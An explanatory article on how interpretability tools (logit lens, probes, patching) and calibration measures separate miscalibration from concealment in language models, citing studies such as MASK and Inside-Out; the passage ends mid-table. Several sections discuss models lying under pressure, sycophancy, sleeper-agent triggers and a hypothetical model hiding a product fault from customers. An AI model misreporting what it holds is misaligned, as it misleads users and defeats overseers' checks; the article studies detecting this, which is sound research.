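# Telling calibration from concealment when a language model knows more than it says

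## How a language model turns its internal state into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers with access to the model can read the numbers that pass between the layers. Sometimes those numbers indicate one answer while the model outputs another, or outputs the same one with much less confidence.

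In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept, such as "cats", in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and then asked the model whether anyone had planted one. When they decoded the intermediate layers, the probability of "yes" climbed to nearly 100 percent around layers 58 to 62. It dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, and the model answered "no" to the plain question.

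This could mean that the model has the answer and hides it, but there are other possible explanations. Late layers may reduce excess confidence on all sorts of questions, or "yes" may become more likely but not likely enough to be the model's answer. The decoding could also be wrong. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how a model's layers produce its answer and what the tools for reading those layers measure.

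### From text to output

The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

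Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the residual stream at any depth is the initial vector plus the sum of everything the components have written so far. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much a particular component contributed to an answer. It also means that no layer deletes anything outright. A later component can only cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding a vector that points the opposite way.

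Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight, then copies a weighted mix of those positions' contents into the current position. Without heads, information from the question could not reach the position where the model produces its answer.

The other part of a layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Each entry in the intermediate result is a neuron. A neuron has a fixed output direction, and its activation sets how far it moves the residual stream along that direction.

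After the last layer, the model applies a final normalization. The standard version subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. Because of the division, a component that lengthens the vector in a direction the output ignores will shrink everything else. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines "entropy neurons", which lower a model's confidence in this way.

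The unembedding then turns the normalized vector into scores. It is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 rows in GPT-2), and multiplying a row by the vector gives that token's score, its logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

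The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", a margin of 2, and other tokens have negligible probability, then "yes" has a probability of 88 percent. Halving all the logits reduces the margin to 1 and the probability of "yes" to 73 percent, but "yes" is still the most likely answer. A component can therefore change a model's confidence substantially without changing its most likely answer.

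Finally, the software picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. The resulting text doesn't show whether "no" was slightly or much more probable than the alternatives.

### Confidence and how to score it

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens. It is the sum of each token's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An even split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90 to 10 split has 0.47, and certainty has 0. High entropy means low confidence, whether or not the top answer is right.

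Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Under the usual definition, given in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a classifier that is 80 percent confident on a set of inputs should be right on 80 percent of them.

Suppose two weather forecasters cover the same 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. Every day, one gives a 70 percent chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated, while the other gives 95 percent and is overconfident. Both always treat rain as the likelier outcome, so both are right on 70 days, and counting correct forecasts cannot tell them apart.

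Log loss can distinguish the two forecasters. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the second forecaster's loss is only 0.05 on a wet day but 3.00 on a dry one. Over the 100 days, the second forecaster averages 0.93 and the first averages 0.61, because the thirty confident misses add far more loss than the second forecaster avoids on the seventy hits.

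Language models learn to predict text by minimizing this same loss, so training rewards any component that reduces overconfidence, even if it never changes which token is ranked first. Nakkiran and colleagues build a theory on this. If a model is 70 percent confident on some set of questions but only 60 percent accurate, simply lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and they argue that training should already have made such easy improvements. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds all the easy improvements, and have only partial proofs that it does.

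Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, were reliably calibrated on question-answering when they replied in a word or a sentence. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Calibration is therefore least safe to assume in chat assistants, including when someone suspects one of concealment.

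Researchers usually measure calibration by computing the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25.

### The logit lens

Normally the unembedding acts only on the output of the last layer. The logit lens applies the final normalization and then the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives the probabilities the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used this method to get their layer-by-layer figures for "yes".

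The lens takes little compute and needs no training, but it assumes that layer 30, say, represents "yes" along the same direction as the final layer. That need not be true, because the residual stream has no built-in coordinate system, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how far off the readings can be. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities for the vocabulary differed from the final layer's by around 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The lens did even worse on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

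These errors are systematic, so they can look like suppression. If the lens overstates "yes" at layer 60 on every prompt, "yes" will appear to fall at the end on every prompt, even without any suppression. Belrose and colleagues also found that the statistics of the residual stream often change sharply at the final layer, which is where a late drop would appear. A lens curve for one token is therefore weak evidence of suppression without the same curve for comparison prompts.

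How the researcher reports the reading also matters. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) compares probabilities over the full vocabulary with probabilities rescaled to cover only the answer options, and notes that in middle layers the top token is often an ordinary word that is not one of the options. Suppose the lens gives "yes" 0.4 percent and "no" 0.1 percent, with the rest on unrelated words. Rescaled to the two answers, "yes" gets 80 percent, which looks like a firm view even though the two answers together had only 0.5 percent of the probability.

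Belrose and colleagues proposed a repair, the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer and removes most of the bias. But it learns by imitating the model's final output, and Anthropic researchers found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that it tended to skip ahead to that output and miss the intermediate steps. This is a drawback when looking for places where a model's middle layers differ from its output. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, translates each layer using the average effect that changes at that layer have on the final one. It agrees closely with the logit lens in the last several layers and is more readable in earlier ones.

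A late drop can also be real without being concealment. In one of the Anthropic experiments, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top Jacobian-lens reading over a range of layers was "orange". In the final layers it switched to "edly", the next token. The reading changed because the last few layers select the next token, not because anything had censored "orange".

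Confidence correction is another innocent cause. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, ran the logit lens on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, as it answered multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy began to rise around layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. Calibration error kept growing until about layer 28, then fell over the last few layers while accuracy hardly changed. The model thus became overconfident and then lost that overconfidence before the output. Three other models showed similar curves. The effect is clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy keeps rising through the layers, so the two trends are hard to separate. These are also lens readings, with the method's usual faults, although the lens is most reliable in late layers.

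Even a perfect lens would show only what information an activation contains. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that this need not be what the model will output or what it relies on internally. Later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and the information that decides the answer may never appear as a top token.

### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the residual stream by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. To look for a representation of truth, for example, the researcher would train the probe on activations from statements labelled true or false, then test it on new statements.

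A high score shows that the layer contains the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never read it. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property. A powerful enough probe can also compute the property from other information in the layer, which the model may not have done. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

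To learn what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they switch off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average value, then record what happens to the answer. Stolfo and colleagues used the average, which disturbs the network less when a component's usual output is far from zero. If the answer changes, the component mattered for that input, provided the ablation did not put the network into a state it never normally enters.

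If removing a component doesn't change the answer, we can conclude much less. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and found that the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was removed, which wrecked the output. If a model can lose an entire layer and still mostly work, a single neuron or head can easily contribute to an answer even though removing it changes nothing, because other components compensate.

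Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" with a margin of +3, and "no" to the same question about Lyon, with a margin of −3. The researcher saves the residual stream at some layer and position in the Paris run, pastes it into the Lyon run and runs the remaining layers. If the Lyon margin rises to +2, the pasted activation was enough to reverse the answer. The same method can test a probe if the researcher transplants only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. If the answer shifts, the model uses the information the probe detected.

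Patching gives more direct evidence than the other methods, but its result depends on which pair of prompts the researcher chose. It also does not show that the transplanted activity is the only route to the answer. Barez and colleagues report that the components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour together typically explain 60 to 80 percent of its variation.

### Scoring a detector

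Probes and lens readings produce scores, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones without depending on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive case scores higher than every negative one.

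Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. It is therefore a very good detector for that model, but this result doesn't show whether the direction the probe reads helps cause the misbehaviour.

A high AUC does not guarantee correct answers either. A model might give "yes" a probability of 4 percent when "yes" is right and 1 percent when it is wrong, with the rest on "no". If the software always picks the more likely token, the model will answer "no" every time and get half of a balanced set of questions wrong. Yet the probability of "yes" has an AUC of 1, because it is always higher when "yes" is right. Lowering the cutoff for answering "yes" from 50 percent to 2 percent would make every answer correct.

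## What separates calibration from concealment

A model's output can differ from what its earlier layers indicate for several reasons. One is a badly placed cutoff, like the one that made the model in the last example answer "no" every time. Someone who finds such a gap can draw one of five conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model does not know the answer | Neither a probe nor the output margin separates right candidates from wrong ones |
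| The model knows, but the decision threshold is in the wrong place | The margin ranks right candidates above wrong ones, and a new cutoff, fitted on other questions, repairs the answers |
| A component lowers confidence and makes the forecast more accurate | Ablating the component raises both confidence and log loss |
| A component suppresses particular content without misleading anyone | Ablating the component brings the content back, and the original text did not deny it |
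| The model misreports | The model gives or relies on one answer elsewhere and states a different one here |

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tells the first two verdicts apart by comparing a probe with the margin when a model's answers are no better than chance. If both have an AUC near 0.5, a linear probe has nothing to recover. The results were close to this when a model was given a long list of an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant would finish at a certain position. The margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58. A high AUC for the margin means the answer reached the output and the cutoff lost it, as happened with a small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions.

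They use the word "concealment" for a different pattern, in which the probe does well and the margin does not. The model has computed the answer, but the direction that carries it does not line up with the output direction for "yes" and "no". This mismatch is a geometric property of the network that could arise by accident, and it need not depend on who is asking or what follows from the answer.

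A refusal is the clearest example of suppression that doesn't mislead. Suppose a user asks for a nerve agent recipe, a component lowers the logits of the chemical names, and the model replies that it won't help. A probe might well find the names in the middle layers, but the user knows that the model has declined to answer. If the model had replied "I don't know", the component could have affected the logits in the same way, but the reply would have been a misreport. Researchers therefore have to read the reply as well as the activations to tell the two cases apart.

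Here, concealment means that a model withholds or misreports an answer it holds, depending on the topic, the audience or the consequences. For example, a model may tell engineers about a fault in a product but tell customers there is none. If it gives both groups the same false answer, it misreports, but the comparison gives no sign of concealment. To establish concealment, a researcher keeps the question fixed, varies a factor such as the audience, and checks that the model's internal answer stays the same. Without that check, the new prompt may have changed the internal answer too. Open refusals also often depend on the topic, but they stay under the fourth verdict because the model doesn't hide that it is refusing.

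### A three-token example

You can't determine the third verdict from a component's appearance, though it is the one people most often try to judge that way. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has three candidate answers, A, B and C, with logits 4, 2 and 0. One component halves all the logits. Another subtracts 3 from the logit of A and leaves the others unchanged.

| | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) | Log loss if the true frequencies are 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | Log loss if they are 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
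|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.83 |
| All logits halved | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 3 subtracted from A | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The two components produce the same three probabilities in a different order, so they raise the entropy by the same amount and entropy alone can't distinguish them. Halving leaves A as the most likely answer, while the subtraction makes B the most likely.

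Whether a component treats all tokens alike or targets a single one doesn't tell us whether it is calibrating or suppressing either, as the last two columns show. Suppose that, over many questions with these logits, A is right 67 percent of the time. Halving then gives the best possible forecast, and the subtraction makes the original forecast worse. But if B is right 67 percent of the time, the model was wrong to favour A, and the subtraction is exactly the correction it needed. Halving helps a bit in that case, but still ranks A above B.

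Targeted corrections are not unusual. In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, the remedy for overconfidence in a model's top answer is to lower the probability of every wording of that answer. Copy suppression, in which an attention head lowers the probability of a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text, can improve predictions in a similar way.

So the test for the third verdict compares the model's log loss with and without the component on questions it has not seen. This comparison has to be made separately for each topic. Suppose a component lowers the loss by 0.05 on 99 percent of questions and raises it by 2 on the remaining 1 percent, all of which concern one company. The average loss still falls by about 0.03, so the component would pass on the average even though it makes the model much worse on the one subject where someone might suspect concealment.

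### Calibrated to what?

The main objection to this test is that log loss rewards agreement with whatever the predictions are scored against, and a language model learns to predict text. People write many false things. In the three-token example, suppose A is true 67 percent of the time but people write B 67 percent of the time. Subtracting 3 from A then gives a loss of 0.83 against the text and 1.25 against the truth. The component therefore calibrates the model well to the text while suppressing correct answers.

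Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration only relative to a chosen distribution of questions and answers, so there is no neutral standard for it. A model can be calibrated on one distribution and badly miscalibrated on another.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, take the objection further. A belief is defective if it is false, but someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. They argue that the internal states of a purely pretrained model are like imaginings in this respect. The function of these states is to help predict text, and a false but simpler picture of the world might do that better than a true one. On this view, the states may represent the world but are not beliefs. Further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers.

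In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that we can't infer how a model works from what its training optimizes. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. A model may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This seems right, but the objection remains, because a model that tracks the truth internally and fits its output to what people write is exactly the kind that would show a gap between the two.

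Instruction tuning adds another target, because human raters reward answers for being helpful or concise as well as for being true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions and reports that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on average and expected calibration error by 13.1 percent. The effect depends on the kind of tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from the Mistral-7B family and found that the one tuned only on example answers, a method that still uses log loss, stayed fairly well calibrated, while the one that also learned from preferences between answers became much worse calibrated.

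The objection therefore limits the test but doesn't invalidate it. A researcher has to say what the component is calibrated to, and for a question about honesty, it should be scored against verified answers. A component that improves the fit to text but worsens the fit to the truth isn't calibrating in this sense. That alone doesn't show misreporting, since the model may hold the popular answer throughout. The test can't settle contested questions, where nobody can verify the answers.

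### Is an output probability an assertion?

A model can misreport its confidence only if it makes a claim about it, and it is unclear whether a model that gives "yes" a probability of 12 percent has claimed that the answer is 12 percent likely to be yes. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, try to find a rule that would turn token probabilities into credences, or degrees of confidence in a proposition.

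The simplest rule takes the model's credence to be the probability it gives to "Yes". But the model could also agree by writing "sure" or "absolutely". Even if we add up the probabilities of all such words, the totals for yes and no sum to less than 1, because some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing each total by their sum fixes this, but ignores words like "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the question. There is no obvious way to combine 70 percent on "Yes" with 12 percent on "probably". The probabilities also change when the question is reworded, even though the proposition is the same.

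Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. A fall in the probability of "yes" is therefore not by itself a change in what the model has claimed. They also repeat earlier researchers' warning that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, so good calibration doesn't prove honesty.

Generated text is a better candidate for an assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that chatbots have the function of informing people, switch between stating facts and telling stories, and defend or retract what they have written. There are also doubts about whether chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, track what the listener thinks, or answer to the norms of assertion. One example in that debate is a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints.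 It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, so it is hard to say that it asserts the temperature. Williams and Bayne settle on the term "proto-assertion" for what chatbots produce, and compare it to a toddler answering "zoo!" when asked about the day.

We can judge a gap between a model's internal state and what it says without deciding what to call that state. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that passing on knowledge may require only that an earlier information state reliably causes the sentence. People who rely on a model's answer need that link.

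A false line in a play is not a misreport, so context matters. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognize this, using sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but is absurd as a sincere statement. The models accepted such sentences far more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet, by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of a coherent control sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models' reasoning suggests that they were recalling a known rule about the paradox, so the result shows that they can recognize the difference between asserting and reciting, but it is weak evidence about whether their own statements match what they hold.

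### What it takes to hold an answer

Saying that a model misreports also assumes that it holds a different answer from the one it gives. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the answers decoded from it are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** it treats "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" alike, and gives opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation.
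- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on it in producing its output.

None of these is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes that had scored over 80 percent on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original data. Coherence has a similar weakness, since "most Westerners believe this" may be nearly as consistent a property as "this is true". As for uniformity, other researchers have found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

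Use is the hardest condition to test and the most important for this purpose. If a researcher pushes a model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation. The test has to cover more than the suspicious answer, because a model that deceives people also benefits from an accurate picture of the facts. If the model holds an answer, that answer should affect what it does in other tasks, even when the model doesn't state it.

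*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also raises the worry that a model's internal representations may not guide its behaviour consistently across prompts. If they don't, it is doubtful whether they are beliefs at all. A gap between what a model represents internally and what it says is poor evidence of misreporting if the gap disappears when someone rephrases the question.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

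A benchmark that counts true answers will rate a knowledgeable model as more honest than an ignorant one, even if the ignorant model's answers always match its beliefs. *BeHonest* (2024), an early honesty benchmark, covers awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, avoidance of deceit, and consistency. All three are worth measuring, but they support different conclusions about whether a model is calibrated or concealing what it knows.

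*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by testing the model on each fact in two ways. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. The model also answers neutral prompts about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A lie is a pressured statement that contradicts that belief, and accuracy is whether the belief matches the facts. Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs go into a separate category from lies.

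Among ten prominent models, the share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

The method does not cover deception by omission, and it infers the intent to mislead from the scenario instead of measuring it. Its automated labels matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels on 86 percent of 150 examples. More seriously, the method treats the neutral answer as the model's belief, so it would classify a model that misreports even without pressure as honest but mistaken. Internal evidence could in principle reveal the misreporting, if that evidence meets the conditions for a held answer.

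### Does misreporting require intent?

Philosophers usually define lying as stating something false that one does not believe. Deception is broader, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the examples of a feint in sport and leaving out information in conversation. Definitions of deception for language models disagree about whether a model's internal states matter. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both a deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) leaves belief aside and looks at observable output, including failures to acknowledge uncertainty. That definition is too broad for judging a gap between what a model knows and what it says, because it could class ordinary overconfidence as deception.

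*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a thought experiment to show the problem with judging deception without considering the mechanism behind it. A system flips one coin to decide whether its statement describes trading on insider information, and another to decide whether it describes admitting this to the user. If the coins are fair, a quarter of its statements describe trading and a cover-up, yet nothing in the system selects for deceiving anyone. A single sampled answer from a language model may also be misleading by chance, so it should be interpreted with similar caution.

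A model misreports, as the term is used here, when it states an answer that contradicts the one it holds, with or without intent. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) similarly uses "lying" for a signal in the residual stream that distinguishes true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. When Pandey silenced a small set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed. A model's agreement with users can therefore change without a matching change in its factual judgement, whatever the model intends.

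Concealment comes closer to intent because it depends on circumstances, so a functional definition of intent helps identify it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes one from Ward and colleagues, in which an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. It requires no claim about consciousness or inner experience.

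Suppose a model tells customers that a faulty product has no fault. A researcher could tell it that the sale is already final, then ask the same question again. If the model now mentions the fault, that is evidence that it denied the fault to secure the sale. A control prompt with an irrelevant addition of the same length would show whether any change of wording has the same effect. If the model still denies the fault, the sale was probably not the reason, though the model may be protecting the company's reputation or repeating an answer fixed by training.

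## Checking whether the model holds the answer and where it is lost

To find out where an answer gets lost, a researcher needs questions with verified answers, preferably yes-or-no questions split equally between the two answers. For every question, the researcher records the answer the model writes, the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no", and the score of a probe on the residual stream.

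These readings are links in a chain. If the software lets the model choose only between the two words, the answer is simply the sign of the margin. The margin in turn comes from the final residual stream:

margin = (unembedding row for "yes" − unembedding row for "no") · final normalized vector

The vector usually has a thousand or more entries, the margin is a single number, and the answer is one of two words. Each step can lose information about the right answer but can't add any. So if the written answers are no better than chance but the margin separates true from false, the information was lost at the last step. If only the probe separates them, it was lost earlier. The margin is worth checking first because it requires no training and no access to the layers. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two output probabilities, so anyone who can see them can compute it.

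### A model that always answers yes

Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Villuri and colleagues gave it premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. They started from 600 proofs (30 logical structures, each written in 20 subject areas) and made a false version of every true conclusion with a single edit. Most edits reversed the meaning, such as by adding "not". A few swapped two parts of the sentence, so the true and false versions used the same words.

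Since half of the conclusions were false, saying YES to everything scored exactly 50 percent. Yet the margin had an AUC of 0.89, and a probe at layer 18 reached 0.96. To make sure the probe wasn't just memorizing structures, Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of them and tested it on the one left out, rotating through all 30.

So the answer had reached the output, but the margins were too high. The answer switches to NO only when the margin falls below zero, and all 1,200 margins were above zero, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above it. If margins with that average and spread followed a bell curve, only about two in a million would fall below zero.

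Villuri and colleagues then moved the cutoff from 0 to about 2.93, again fitting it on 29 structures and testing on the thirtieth. With this cutoff, the answer is YES only when YES gets at least 95 percent of the combined probability of YES and NO. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. They also got 81 percent without labels by setting the cutoff at the median margin, which works if you know that half the answers should be yes.

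No cutoff could do much better here. The average margins for true and false conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If the two groups form bell curves of equal width, that distance gives an AUC of 0.89, and a cutoff halfway between them gets just over 80 percent of cases right. Most of the remaining errors come from overlap between the two groups.

Worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the new cutoff. With four examples, the average margin moved to almost zero and accuracy rose to 82 percent, while the AUC barely changed (0.88 to 0.89). The examples reordered the questions somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins before and after, but the shift in the average margin accounts for most of the gain. Someone who can't see the probabilities can therefore use worked examples as a rough test for a misplaced cutoff. Letting the model reason at length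 raised accuracy to 90 percent, more than a new cutoff could, perhaps because the extra tokens allowed more computation.

The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however well the margin ranked the questions. A cutoff fitted on one phrasing gave 77 to 83 percent accuracy on another with a similar offset, but 63 to 75 percent when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

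This complicates the test for concealment, in which a researcher changes the audience and checks whether the answer changes. Changing the audience also changes the wording of the prompt, which can move the offset by itself. Researchers can help separate the two effects by including neutral questions in both versions. If the margins shift by the same amount on neutral and sensitive questions, the wording is the likelier cause. A general offset can't explain a shift that appears only on the sensitive questions.

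A new cutoff doesn't fix every fault in the output. The 8B model got 94 percent right when it was restricted to YES or NO, but only 85 percent when it could write freely, largely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word. In another version of the test, "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, an almost perfect ranking in reverse. The model could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones but had swapped the letters. To a researcher who saw only the answers, this would look a lot like deliberate lying.

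At least in this family, the constant YES looks like a weakness of small pretrained models rather than a result of assistant training, where human raters like agreeable answers. The base version of the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES almost every time, while the base 4B model had almost no offset.

### What a probe adds to the margin

When a model's answers are at chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations:

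| Their term | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What has gone wrong | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | The cutoff is in the wrong place | A new cutoff or a better prompt |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | The output direction misses the computed answer | Access to the model's internals |
| Absence | Low | Low, about equal to the margin's | No further answer is linearly readable | Nothing tested here |

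"Concealment" in this table means a misaligned readout, not deceit.

The logic questions were overwhelmingly a case of miscalibration. The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the 0.6B model, 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. These gaps may overstate how much information is missing from the output, because only the probe learned from labelled examples. Still, on the 82 questions that the 4B model answered wrongly, a probe trained on other structures gave the right verdict 63 percent of the time.

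The probe may have learned to recognize plausibility rather than logic, since a true conclusion may sound more plausible than its edited version. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that nothing could be verified, the probe still had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 when the premises were there. For negated sentences, the AUC without premises was 0.93. The best evidence that the probe detected logic came from sentences whose parts had swapped roles, where its AUC was only 0.59 without the premises but 0.92 with them.

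The ant-on-a-grid task was a control for this problem. Each candidate answer is a pair of coordinates, and every false candidate was the true endpoint of some other path. Nobody can identify a false one without following the moves, and a probe given only the candidates scored 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, both the margin and the full probe stayed close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the model had worked out part of the answer and the output had lost some of it. The comparison therefore doesn't always produce a gap, though a failed probe is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

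So far the model only had to judge a conclusion. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves, probes again seemed to predict whether it would be correct. They then trained a simple classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, with careful correctness labels, this classifier had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe. The classifier did well because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and incomplete conclusions, which are visible in the answer.

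Poor labels made the problem worse. A keyword check marked 15.7 percent of the answers as correct, but two stronger language models acting as judges marked 5.5 percent as correct. With the keyword labels, the text classifier and the probe scored almost the same (0.87 and 0.86), because the labels partly measured how the answer looked. A good probe score on free-form answers therefore can't establish that the model's internals held information beyond what was in the text, though these results don't rule it out.

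### Larger claims about hidden knowledge

Other researchers have reported much bigger gaps. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

K is an AUC computed within a single question. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of writing the answer or "P(True)", the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than any output-based score.

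One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
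| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

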